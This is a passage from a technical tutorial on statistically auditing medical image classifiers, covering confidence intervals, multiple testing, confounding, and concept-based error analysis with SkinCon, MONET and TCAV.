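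For sensitivity, n is the number of diseased images, not the size of the slice. A slice with 40 melanomas gives the same interval for sensitivity whether it contains 400 images or 4,000. The chest X-ray study by Bissoto and colleagues included 711 images of morbidly obese patients. The margin of error for these images was 3 percentage points for accuracy but 8 for sensitivity because, judging by the reported rates, only about 160 of them showed an enlarged heart.

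The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 40 melanoma images are four photographs each of ten patients, the classifier may get all four photographs of a patient right or all four wrong. In that case there are only ten independent results, and eight correct out of ten gives an interval of 49% to 94%.

A bootstrap can produce a confidence interval that accounts for patients with several images. The auditor draws a new sample from the test set with replacement, recalculates the metric, repeats this at least a thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The auditor should draw patients rather than images, and include all of a patient's images each time that patient is drawn. Drawing images separately would treat images of the same patient as independent evidence and make the interval too narrow. Olesen and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping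 one image per patient, although their stated reason was to limit the effect of wrong labels.

To test a gap, an auditor compares the slice with the images outside it. In the earlier ink example, the classifier missed 24 of 60 melanomas with ink and 24 of 240 without. That difference of 30 percentage points is 5.7 times its standard error, well above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. With a sixth as many images and the same miss rates, the counts would be 4 of 10 and 4 of 40. Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts, then gives a p-value of 0.04, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if ink made no difference.

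An audit can also miss a real gap when a slice is small. By the standard formula, an auditor needs about 200 diseased images in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference in sensitivity between 80% and 90%. A non-significant gap in a slice with 20 melanomas is therefore weak evidence that the classifier works equally well there. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to plan sample sizes, including when the groups differ in size.

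In very large slices, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) therefore tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance the auditor chooses, such as five percentage points, rather than whether it differs from zero.

### Testing many slices at once

Suppose an auditor tests 48 concepts separately among diseased and disease-free images, which makes 96 tests. If the classifier has no real gaps, each test has a 5% chance of a false finding, so the auditor should expect about five false findings (96 × 0.05 = 4.8). If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is over 99%.

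The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Only p-values below 0.05 / 96, or about 0.0005, then count. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but it also discards many real gaps. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among the flagged results. It works as follows:

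1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank k a limit of k/m × 0.05.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Flag that result and every result ranked above it in the list.

In this invented example with 96 tests, no p-value after the sixth is below its limit.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Below limit? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
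| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.0018 | 0.0016 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.0090 | 0.0026 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.0140 | 0.0031 | no | no |

The fourth concept's p-value is below its limit, so the procedure flags all four concepts, including the third. Bonferroni would flag two. The small ink example, with a p-value of 0.04, would need a rank of at least 77 out of 96 to be flagged.

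*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies the same procedure to subgroups and calls the quantity it controls the "false flagging rate". Concept slices overlap, since an image can contain both ink and a ruler, so the tests are not independent. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* shows that the procedure still works for overlapping groups in large samples if the outcome is binary, such as right or wrong.

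A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over many audits, so more than 5% of the flags in a particular audit can be false. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that if no group has a real gap, every flag is false, and the rate becomes the probability of flagging anything. An auditor also has to count every slice examined, including those discarded after a quick look.

### Why a chosen slice needs fresh data

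The error rate measured on the worst slice tends to overstate its true error rate, and corrections for multiple testing don't fix this. If 50 slices of 40 images each all have a true error rate of 20%, the average slice will contain eight errors, but the worst will typically contain about 14, or 35%. The excess is due to chance, so the expected error rate on another 40 images of the same kind is still 20%.

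The remedy is to split the data by patient, search for slices in one part and measure them in the other. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* suggests using the first part to fit a regression tree, which repeatedly splits the data on recorded attributes, and the second to test the resulting groups. Bissoto and colleagues similarly defined automatically discovered groups on 22,263 validation images and measured them on the separate test images.

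The same rule applies when a person notices a pattern. If a reviewer looks through the errors and sees a lot of ink, those errors cannot independently test the hypothesis they suggested. The radiologist noticed the missing chest drains in the same test images on which the team then measured the gap. Later experiments on CheXpert are therefore important evidence that the drain effect was not peculiar to that test set.

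### How prevalence changes the metrics

A gap can be much larger than chance would explain and still come from case mix. The simplest difference in case mix is in prevalence, the share of images with the disease. In an example in the previous section, prevalence alone raised the error rate for inked images. It also affects precision. In the invented example below, the classifier has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95% in both slices.

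| | Slice A | Slice B |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With disease | 100 | 500 |
| Diseased images detected | 60 | 300 |
| False alarms | 45 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| Precision | 57% | 92% |

The classifier looks much worse on slice B by accuracy and much better by precision, but neither difference measures how it handles diseased or disease-free images. In the chest X-ray study, prevalence in the discovered groups ranged from 8% to 61%. If every group had the overall sensitivity and specificity, this variation alone would produce accuracies of about 0.90 at 8% prevalence and 0.65 at 61%.

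AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, but it can still mislead because it measures only how a classifier ranks the images within a slice, not whether all the scores in that slice are too low. Suppose the diseased images in one slice score 0.70 and 0.80, and the disease-free ones 0.30 and 0.40. In another slice, the diseased images score 0.35 and 0.45, and the disease-free ones 0.05 and 0.10. The AUROC is 1 in both slices, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier detects every diseased image in the first and none in the second.

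Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed xAUC, which compares positive cases in one group with negative cases in the other. They applied it to a model that scored criminal defendants in the United States on whether they would avoid reoffending. The AUROC was slightly higher among Black defendants (0.737) than among white defendants (0.701), but the model ranked Black defendants who did not reoffend above white defendants who violently reoffended only 60.4% of the time, compared with 81.3% when the groups were reversed. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) extends the measure to several groups and warns that AUROC within each group can miss such differences in clinical models too.

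AUROC also depends on how hard the cases in a slice are to tell apart. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, used patients' earlier discharge summaries to estimate how likely each diagnosis was before the X-ray. For oedema, which is fluid in the lungs, the AUROC was 0.90 in the quarter of patients at lowest prior risk and 0.812 in the quarter at highest risk. With a single threshold for everyone, though, sensitivity was higher and specificity lower in the high-risk patients, because their scores were higher overall. The model can therefore look better or worse on high-risk patients depending on the metric.

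### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the classifier's score and the correct answer:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)²

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the score for image i, and y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not. A lower Brier score is better, and it needs no threshold. In the example with two perfect AUROCs, the Brier score is 0.095 in the first slice and 0.184 in the second, which reflects that the second slice's diseased images score too low. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, note that the Brier score combines calibration with the ability to separate diseased from disease-free images. A poor value doesn't show which of the two caused it.

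Olesen and colleagues used the Brier score to rank the groups found by their slice discovery method, and argued that it allows meaningful comparisons between groups. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns against comparing it between populations with different prevalence. A classifier that gives every image a predicted probability equal to the prevalence has a Brier score of 0.09 when 10% of images show the disease and 0.25 when 50% do. The second score is much worse, although the classifier is equally uninformative in both cases.

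This objection mostly doesn't apply to Olesen and colleagues' use of the score, because they clustered diseased and disease-free images separately. Each group therefore had a prevalence of either 100% or 0%, and they could compare groups with the same label. They could not have calculated AUROC within these groups, since it needs both kinds of image. To allow for chance, they bootstrapped each group and chose as worst the one whose interval had the highest lower limit, so that a small group could not be chosen because of a few bad images. An auditor comparing groups that mix diseased and disease-free images should first equalize their prevalence or report the score separately for each label.

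### When a third factor explains the gap

Even sensitivity can differ between slices because one contains harder cases. In this invented test set, most melanomas with ink are thin, and thin melanomas are harder to detect. Thickness is therefore a confounder, meaning a factor associated with both the attribute (ink) and the error (a missed melanoma).

| | Detected with ink | Detected without ink |
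|---|---|---|
| Thin melanomas | 48 of 80 (60%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Thick melanomas | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| All melanomas | 67 of 100 (67%) | 83 of 100 (83%) |

Overall, the classifier detects a smaller share of melanomas with ink than without it, but it detects a slightly larger share among thin melanomas and among thick ones. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because the classifier misses thin melanomas more often, and 80% of the inked melanomas are thin compared with 20% of the others. The classifier still detects only 67% of inked melanomas in this population, but we would not expect removing the ink to raise that figure.

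Splitting the comparison by the confounder is called stratification. The chest-drain test in the previous section used a related method, balancing, which made drains equally common in men and women. Wang and colleagues used matching, pairing each diseased image with a disease-free one from a patient at similar prior risk. With matching, the AUROC for pneumothorax fell from 0.879 to 0.722. The researchers could not tell whether it fell because the model had been using signs of the patient's medical history in the image or because disease-free images from high-risk patients are harder to classify.

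Another option is to reweight the whole test set until it resembles the slice on the suspected confounder, and then compare performance. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, describe this method and show that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups if the groups' data differ. They also point out that if a model does badly on a certain kind of case because it saw few of them in training, and one group has more such cases, reweighting makes the gap disappear even though the model is at fault. A gap that disappears after reweighting may therefore still be harmful.

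None of these methods works when the attribute and the confounder always occur together. Wu, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Generalizability and Performance of an Ultrasound Deep Learning Model*, tested a network that detects a sign of pneumothorax in lung ultrasound, using 641 clips from three hospitals. Specificity differed significantly between hospitals (p = 0.006). But every clip from the Chilean hospital came from one manufacturer's machines, so the effect of that hospital cannot be separated from the effect of its machines.

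### Regression adjustment in a mammography study

Stratifying by several confounders at once quickly leaves too few images in each group. Logistic regression is an alternative that estimates all the effects together:

log(odds of a miss) = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub> × distortion + b<sub>2</sub> × density + b<sub>3</sub> × age + …

The odds of a miss are the number of misses divided by the number of detections. Raising e to the power b<sub>1</sub> gives the odds ratio for distortion, which is the odds with distortion divided by the odds without it when the other factors are the same. The regression reduces the data needed by assuming that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount in every kind of patient. It can adjust only for recorded factors.

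*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) used this approach on mammograms from four hospitals in one American institution. The network classified small image patches as normal or potentially abnormal. The abnormal patches were areas that a radiologist had marked for follow-up, and the normal ones came from elsewhere in the same images or from negative mammograms. On a test set of 13,390 patches from 5,404 patients, the network had an AUROC of 0.975 and a sensitivity of 0.927. Only 175 of the patches were from confirmed cancers, so a false negative is usually a patch that a radiologist found suspicious, not a missed cancer.

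The researchers fitted separate regressions for false negatives and false positives. The false-negative regression used the 6,142 abnormal patches and included race, age, breast density, biopsy result and type of finding. The false-positive regression used the 7,248 normal patches and included only race, age and density, because a normal patch has no finding or biopsy result.

Architectural distortion had the clearest link with false negatives. Sensitivity was 0.810 on the 413 patches with distortion, so the network missed 19% of them, compared with about 6% of the other abnormal patches. These figures imply an unadjusted odds ratio of about 3.4. After adjustment it was 2.6 (95% interval 1.8 to 3.6), so the other recorded factors explain only part of the gap. The paper also gives a risk ratio of 1.037, but that cannot be the ratio of the two miss rates, which is about 3.

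Breast density was linked to false positives. The odds of a false positive were 2.4 times as high in heterogeneously dense breasts as in almost entirely fatty ones, and 3.9 times as high in extremely dense breasts. Judged by precision alone, the model would have seemed to do better on extremely dense breasts (0.88) than on fatty ones (0.83), because 56% of the patches from extremely dense breasts were abnormal, compared with 19% of those from fatty breasts. The study found no significant link between density and false negatives, but this result is less reliable because one of the reported odds ratios lies outside its own confidence interval.

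The findings on race are weaker. Sensitivity was 0.918 for White patients, 0.931 for Black patients and 0.938 for patients of other races. After adjustment, the difference from White patients was not significant for Black patients (p = 0.25) and was borderline for patients of other races (p = 0.050). The abstract reports that White patients were significantly more likely to have false negatives, but the discussion states that race had no significant association with them. Race was not significantly associated with false positives after adjustment.

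Several unadjusted differences by race and age were highly significant, and the researchers attribute the change after adjustment to confounding. But their unadjusted tests treated 200 bootstrap results as separate observations, so running more resamples could make almost any gap significant. The same tests gave a p-value of 0.575 for architectural distortion, despite its much higher miss rate. The paper also doesn't describe grouping patches by patient in the bootstrap or the regressions, so its intervals may be too narrow. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all 22 adjusted comparisons, architectural distortion and the two denser breast categories would still be significant, but race would not.

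## Which concepts are over-represented among the errors?

After filtering a test set down to the images the classifier got wrong, an auditor can measure how often each concept appears in them and compare that with a reference set of images. A concept is over-represented if it is more common among the errors than in the reference set. These statistics describe what the images contain. They use the classifier's predictions only to sort images into right and wrong, so they don't show how the classifier reached those predictions.

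### Measuring the difference

Suppose a classifier sorts 3,000 skin lesions into melanoma and benign, with these invented results for ulcers:

| Group | Images | With an ulcer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed melanomas | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Detected melanomas | 250 | 100 | 40% |
| False alarms on benign lesions | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| Benign lesions correctly cleared | 2,600 | 71 | 2.7% |
| All images | 3,000 | 210 | 7% |

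Let p<sub>1</sub> be the share of errors with the concept and p<sub>0</sub> the share of the reference set with it. If the errors are missed melanomas and the reference set is detected melanomas, p<sub>1</sub> is 0.20 and p<sub>0</sub> is 0.40.

| Statistic | Calculation | Result for ulcers |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence difference | p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub> | −0.20 |
| Odds ratio | [p<sub>1</sub>/(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)] / [p<sub>0</sub>/(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)] | 0.25 / 0.67 = 0.38 |
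| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin √p<sub>1</sub> − 2 arcsin √p<sub>0</sub> | 0.93 − 1.37 = −0.44 |

The prevalence difference, odds ratio and Cohen's h all show that ulcers are less common among the misses. The prevalence difference, 20 fewer ulcers per 100 images, is the easiest to interpret. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. Cohen's h stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so for groups of a given size, the same h is about equally easy to detect whether the concept is rare or common. By convention, an h of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels have no clinical meaning.

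The choice of measure matters when an auditor ranks many concepts. A rise from 2% to 7% and a rise from 50% to 55% are both 5 percentage points, but the odds ratios are 3.7 and 1.2, and the values of h are 0.25 and 0.10. Ranking by odds ratio tends to put rare concepts at the top. If one of the 50 missed melanomas has a tattoo and none of the detected ones does, the odds ratio is infinite because of a single image. Reporting the counts and a confidence interval guards against this. For ulcers, the usual 95% interval for the log odds ratio is log(odds ratio) ± 1.96√(1/10 + 1/40 + 1/100 + 1/150), which corresponds to an odds ratio between 0.18 and 0.78.

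### Choosing the reference set

The same 50 missed melanomas give quite different results with other reference sets:

| Reference set | Share with an ulcer | Prevalence difference | Odds ratio | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 7% | +13 points | 3.3 | +0.39 |
| All correct predictions | 6% | +14 points | 3.9 | +0.43 |
| Detected melanomas | 40% | −20 points | 0.38 | −0.44 |

Ulcers are over-represented among the misses in the first two comparisons and under-represented in the last. This is because 2,600 of the 2,850 correct predictions are benign lesions, which rarely have ulcers. Almost any typical feature of melanoma would look over-represented when the misses are compared with all correct predictions, even a feature that helped the classifier. Comparing the misses with all images has the same problem, and the reference set then also includes the misses themselves, which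 pulls the difference towards zero. To find out what distinguishes missed melanomas from detected ones, the auditor has to compare the misses with correct cases of the same class.

For false alarms, the matching reference set is the benign lesions that the classifier cleared. Ulcers appear in 29% of the false alarms and 2.7% of the cleared lesions, an odds ratio of 14.5. The two comparisons show the same reversal as the ECG cables did for atelectasis, which is consistent with a classifier that treats ulcers as evidence of cancer. Pooling all 150 errors would hide this reversal, showing only that ulcers appear in 26% of the errors and 6% of the correct predictions.

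A doctor who has the prediction but not yet the diagnosis needs to know how often a "benign" prediction is wrong. Of the 81 ulcerated lesions the classifier labels benign, 10 (12%) are melanomas, compared with 40 of the 2,569 lesions without ulcers that it labels benign (1.6%). A "benign" prediction is therefore less trustworthy for an ulcerated lesion, even though the classifier misses a smaller share of ulcerated melanomas (9%) than of other melanomas (21%).

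Even "the same class" can be too broad, because a label such as "malignant" covers several cancers that look different. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, dealt with a similar problem by estimating an odds ratio within each disease:

log odds(concept) = a<sub>disease</sub> + b × group

This is logistic regression, as in the mammography study, but with a separate baseline a<sub>disease</sub> for each disease. The groups were images of dark and light skin. Annotators had marked erythema (redness) far less often on dark skin (odds ratio 0.17), possibly because it is harder to see there. An auditor could use the same formula with missed and detected cases as the groups. A disease contributes to the estimate only if it occurs in both groups and has images both with and without the concept.

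### Expert labels in SkinCon

Concepts have to be annotated before an auditor can count them. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known set of expert labels for skin disease. It covers 3,230 images from Fitzpatrick17k, a collection taken from two online atlases, and 656 from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), in which biopsies confirmed every diagnosis.

Two dermatologists listed 48 concepts that their profession uses to describe skin, including shapes, colours, types of lesion such as papules and plaques, and surface changes such as scale and ulcers. One dermatologist with six years of experience then marked the concepts present in each image. Daneshjou and colleagues used these labels to explain the mistakes of DeepDerm, an existing skin cancer classifier.

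The concepts are unevenly distributed. In the larger set, annotators marked erythema in 2,139 images and plaques in 1,967, but blue, grey and burrows in only five each. Only 22 of the 48 concepts appear in at least 50 images there. The team chose 50 as the cut-off because simple concept detectors stopped becoming more accurate at about that number. When the two sets are combined, 25 concepts meet the cut-off. The DDI set contains 13 ulcers and no pustules or blisters, so an auditor who tested a classifier on DDI alone could say little about its performance on ulcers and nothing about the other two.

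Later users have dropped the rarest concepts. Li and colleagues kept 22, and *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026) kept 18. Dropping rare concepts makes the statistics more stable, but the audit can no longer find error patterns tied to those concepts.

Daneshjou and colleagues checked the labels in two ways. A board-certified dermatologist reviewed 323 images and agreed with 1,056 of the 1,082 concepts marked in them (97.6%). The reviewer saw the existing labels and ticked those that seemed right, so the reviewer could catch wrongly added concepts but not missing ones. Two other dermatologists labelled 956 images independently, and their annotations matched the originals 94% of the time.

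That second figure is less impressive than it looks if it counts all 48 yes-or-no decisions for each image. The reviewed images had an average of 3.35 concepts, so an annotator who answered "no" every time would have agreed with the original labels about 93% of the time. Separate agreement figures for each concept would be more informative for an auditor, especially for rare concepts.

### Automatic scores from MONET

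Labelling by hand is impractical for the largest collections, such as the ISIC archive, which has more than 70,000 magnified images of skin lesions. In 2024, researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford University published MONET (medical concept retriever) in *Nature Medicine*. The University of Washington's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) describes it as a model that scores how well an image represents a concept expressed in words.

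MONET learned from 105,550 pairs of images and text, about half from research articles and half from 55 medical textbooks. One network turns an image into an embedding of 768 numbers, and another does the same for text. Training adjusts both networks so that an image and its caption have similar embeddings, while an image and another image's caption do not. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Nobody has to label concepts for training, because the captions already mention many of them.

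To score an image for ulcers, MONET compares it with two texts. One reads "This is a skin image of ulcer", and the other is the same phrase without the final word. The score is

score = e<sup>s<sub>c</sub>/λ</sup> / (e<sup>s<sub>c</sub>/λ</sup> + e<sup>s<sub>r</sub>/λ</sup>)

where s<sub>c</sub> is the image's similarity to the text with the concept, s<sub>r</sub> is its similarity to the text without it, and λ is a constant set during training. If s<sub>c</sub> is 0.24, s<sub>r</sub> is 0.23 and λ is 0.01, the score is 0.73. A score of 0.5 means that adding the word "ulcer" makes the text fit the image neither better nor worse. The researchers average the score over several phrasings, which makes it less sensitive to wording. It ranks images by how ulcer-like they are, but 0.73 doesn't mean a 73% chance that an ulcer is present.

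The researchers tested these scores on 1,645 images with SkinCon labels, using the 21 concepts that had at least 30 examples. In their first reported results, MONET had a mean AUROC of 0.766. A network trained directly on SkinCon labels scored 0.692, as did CLIP, OpenAI's general-purpose model for matching images with text. The claim in the published version is more modest than this lead suggests. On its code page, the research group, suinleelab, describes MONET as competitive with supervised models, and the University of Washington calls it comparable.

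An AUROC of 0.766 may be enough to reveal a trend across thousands of images, but many individual images will still have misleading concept scores. If these scoring mistakes are equally common among the classifier's errors and in the reference set, they mainly make real differences look smaller. But if MONET confuses a concept with something that is more common among the classifier's errors, the concept can seem over-represented when it isn't.

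### Comparing two sets of images

MONET's method for finding concepts that distinguish two sets of images is "concept differential analysis". It works as follows:

1. Scale every image embedding to length 1 and average the embeddings within each set.
2. Subtract one average from the other.
3. Take the dot product of this difference with the embedding of each concept's text, also scaled to length 1.

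As a formula, with m<sub>+</sub> and m<sub>−</sub> for the two averages and t<sub>c</sub> for the concept's text:

D(c) = (m<sub>+</sub> − m<sub>−</sub>) · t<sub>c</sub>

The dot product of two embeddings of length 1 is their cosine similarity, so D(c) is the average similarity to the concept in one set minus the average in the other. If the averages are 0.26 and 0.23, D(c) is 0.03. D(c) is similar to a prevalence difference, but it doesn't require a threshold for deciding whether each image contains the concept. However, it doesn't show how many images contain the concept, because a slight shift in every image can give the same value as a large shift in a few.

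The researchers used the method to compare 10,091 malignant images with 61,151 benign ones from ISIC. Ulcers, erosion, a warty surface, and pink and blue colours were most strongly associated with the malignant images. Ulcers and erosion are known signs of skin cancer. Orange stickers had the strongest association with benign images, followed by pale patches and salmon colour. According to the University of Washington, one explanation is that doctors often used the stickers on children, whose lesions tend to be benign. A classifier could learn to use the sticker as a shortcut for predicting "benign".

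The associations also varied by hospital. Redness was associated with malignant lesions in images from Barcelona and with benign ones in images from Vienna. Springer Nature Communities' *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models* highlights this variation as important for moving models between sites. One supporting result is that most of the 1,000 reddest Barcelona images were malignant and most of the Vienna ones were benign. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of all the Barcelona images were malignant, compared with 18% of the Vienna ones, so a random sample would show much the same contrast. The differential analysis avoids this problem because it compares malignant with benign images within each hospital.

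### Using MONET to audit errors

A classifier may or may not learn patterns in its training data, such as orange stickers and redness. The MONET researchers first cluster the test images by appearance. They then compare each cluster with below-average accuracy to the most similar cluster with above-average accuracy, and list the concepts that are stronger in the low-accuracy cluster. The clusters are matched by appearance, so their reference labels may differ. If the low-accuracy cluster contains more cancers, the list may partly describe cancer rather than the errors.

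The researchers tested the method on classifiers with known faults. They trained each one on 500 malignant images with a certain concept and 500 benign images without it, then reversed the pattern in the test set. The average AUROC fell from 0.779 in validation to 0.458 on the test set. Across 100 such tests, MONET ranked a planted concept first in 59% and among its top three in 89%. The corresponding figures for CLIP were 27% and 66%.

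These success rates come from a lenient test. About 20 clusters per test had below-average accuracy, and the researchers counted a success if any of them produced the right concept. They also accepted any concept that the selection of images had accidentally tied to the label, so each test had two right answers on average. The comparison with CLIP is more useful than the 89%, because CLIP had the same advantages.

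The method was then applied to classifiers from the two hospitals. The classifier trained on Vienna images had an AUROC of 0.885 in Vienna and 0.707 in Barcelona. In one cluster where it performed poorly, which MONET characterised by erythema and salmon colour, it misclassified 55 of 74 malignant lesions as benign. The classifier trained on Barcelona images had an AUROC of 0.844 in Barcelona and 0.741 in Vienna. In its worst cluster, where the images were pinkish and red, it misclassified 103 of 197 benign lesions as malignant.

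Both results could mean that the classifiers learned a different meaning for redness at each hospital, but they could also reflect how common malignancy was in the training images. A classifier trained where 18% of images are malignant tends to give lower scores than one trained where half are, so it may miss more cancers of every colour at the second hospital. An auditor could test between these explanations by comparing the miss rate for red malignant lesions with the rate for other malignant lesions from the same hospital.

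### What has followed

Newer models do slightly better than MONET at recognising concepts. *Derm1M* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset of 1,029,761 image-text pairs covering 130 concepts, and a family of models called DermLIP trained on it. One of these models had an AUROC 2.3 percentage points higher than MONET's on 32 SkinCon concepts and level with it on Derm7pt, a dataset of signs of melanoma. MONET also did worse on faint rulers and on nails in the highest-scoring ISIC images for each artefact. An auditor who relied on it could therefore underestimate how common rulers are among the errors.

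The small gain from ten times as many pairs is less surprising given that the new dataset reuses images and captions. Yan and colleagues wrote up to three texts for each of 403,563 images. Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, found that 378,678 of 423,016 captions occurred more than once, one of them 2,945 times.

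MONET is still used, mainly to find and annotate concepts in research, according to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*. Published datasets now also include automatic scores. For example, MILK10k, which *PRISM* describes as 10,480 images of 5,240 lesions from five countries, includes concept probabilities generated by an image-text model.

In October 2026, Wermelinger and colleagues instead merged human descriptions from four sources into one dataset, SkinLex, using SkinCon's 48 concepts. For sources that had only captions, they used a language model to label the concepts from the captions.

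| Source | Records kept | Origin of the concept labels |
|---|---|---|
| SkinCon | 3,642 | Dermatologists' annotations |
| DermaCon-IN (clinics in South India) | 5,405 | Clinicians' annotations |
| MM-Skin | 7,500 | Extracted from captions and dialogues |
| PASSION (skin conditions in sub-Saharan Africa) | 3,864 | Extracted from two expert captions per image |
| Total | 20,411 | |

Merging helps with rare concepts, but the records with a given concept often come mostly from one source. PASSION contributes 92.4% of the records with excoriation (scratch marks), and MM-Skin contributes 96.7% of those with the concept "blue". Suppose a classifier gets 30% of PASSION images wrong and 15% of the others, whether or not they show scratch marks. Its error rate would be 29% on images with scratch marks and 18% overall, so scratch marks would be over-represented among the errors even though they don't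 affect the classifier's accuracy. An auditor using SkinLex should therefore compare errors with correct cases from the same source. The language model may also record a concept as absent when the caption didn't mention it.

The researchers also tested how many concepts a program needs to sort the records into nine broad groups of disease from the concepts alone. They could remove up to 18 of the 48 without a significant fall in AUROC, but only eight without a significant fall in average precision. This suggests that some concepts carry overlapping information. That alone isn't enough reason for an auditor to drop them, because a concept that adds little to diagnosis can still mark a group of errors.

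### When an over-represented concept is not the cause

Overlap between concepts makes it hard to tell which one, if any, leads to the errors. Even in the MONET researchers' controlled tests, tying papules to malignancy in the training images unintentionally associated plaques with benign lesions. In a real dataset, an ulcer often has a crust on it, so if a classifier struggles with ulcers, crusts will probably be over-represented among its errors too.

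The concept may also be common in images that are hard to classify for other reasons. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports 823 magnified skin images that every tested model misclassified, when chance would have produced between zero and about three. The paper suggests that the cause may lie in the images themselves, in biases from training, or in data and designs that the models share. A concept that is frequent in ambiguous images will be over-represented among the errors of almost any classifier, including one that ignores the concept.

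A concept can also influence the classifier without being over-represented among the errors. If the pneumothorax network did rely on chest drains, that reliance would explain why drains were rare among its misses.

Changing a concept in the images and measuring how the predictions change gives much better evidence of cause than counting how often the concept appears with each class. *DDxBasis* (2026), which describes a method for explaining medical image classifiers, includes a test in which the researchers drew a green dot on images as an artificial shortcut. When they moved the dot onto other classes in the test images, the performance of classifiers trained with the dot fell by 25.1 points in one case and 11.5 in another. A classifier trained without the dot scored about the same before and after (84.6 and 84.9). Counting how often the dot accompanied each class would have given the same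 result for both kinds of classifier, so it could not have shown which ones had learned to use the dot.

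## Which concepts drive the wrong predictions?

Concept influence statistics estimate how a classifier's score would change if a concept were stronger or weaker. Some methods change the concept inside the network, and others change it in the image.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in a network's embedding space that separates images with a concept from images without it. To obtain a CAV for ulcers, an auditor takes these steps:

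1. Collect a set of images with ulcers and a set of random images. They need not come from the classifier's training data.
2. Run both sets through the network and record each image's embedding at a chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of embeddings.
4. Take the vector at right angles to the boundary between them, pointing towards the ulcer images, and scale it to length 1.

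The auditor can then calculate how a small step in that direction would change the network's output for one image:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the embedding of image x, v is the CAV, and h is the output for the class of interest, such as "malignant", before the network converts it to a probability. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the output rises with each number in the embedding. If an embedding had only two numbers, with a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8), S would be 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. A positive value means that making the embedding more ulcer-like raises the output for "malignant". An audit table could list such values in its explanation column.

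The TCAV (testing with CAVs) score is the share of images in a set that have a positive S. If S is positive for 200 of 250 melanomas, the score is 0.80. The score doesn't depend on the size of S, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one.

Even a meaningless set of images produces a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore train each CAV many times, typically 500, with different random images, and test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. With so many runs, even an average very close to 0.5 can be statistically significant. A significant score can also point to the wrong concept. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) applied TCAV to 16 classifiers that each had one known target concept, and TCAV identified the target in 11.

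### Comparing TCAV scores between errors and correct predictions

Kim and colleagues calculate the score over all images of a class, but the formula works for any set of images. An auditor can therefore compare the score for missed melanomas with the score for detected ones. The results below are invented.

| Concept | Missed melanomas with S > 0 | Detected melanomas with S > 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
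| Ulcer | 45 of 50 (0.90) | 220 of 250 (0.88) | +0.02 |
| Hair | 10 of 50 (0.20) | 120 of 250 (0.48) | −0.28 |

A more ulcer-like embedding would raise the score of nearly every melanoma, missed or detected. The classifier's response to ulcers therefore doesn't distinguish the two groups, although the missed melanomas may well have fewer ulcers. Its response to hair differs between the groups, as more hair would lower the score for 80% of the missed melanomas and 52% of the detected ones.

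This doesn't yet show that hair caused the misses, because S estimates the effect of adding a concept, not whether the concept is present. If few of the missed melanomas show hair, hair can't explain many of the misses. The auditor also needs the concept annotations and should check whether the difference holds among images that contain hair.

The auditor should score both groups with the same CAVs, so that differences between CAVs don't appear as differences between groups. The auditor can then bootstrap the patients to get a confidence interval for the difference between the groups. Training 500 CAVs reduces the uncertainty about the concept's direction, but not the uncertainty from having only 50 missed melanomas.

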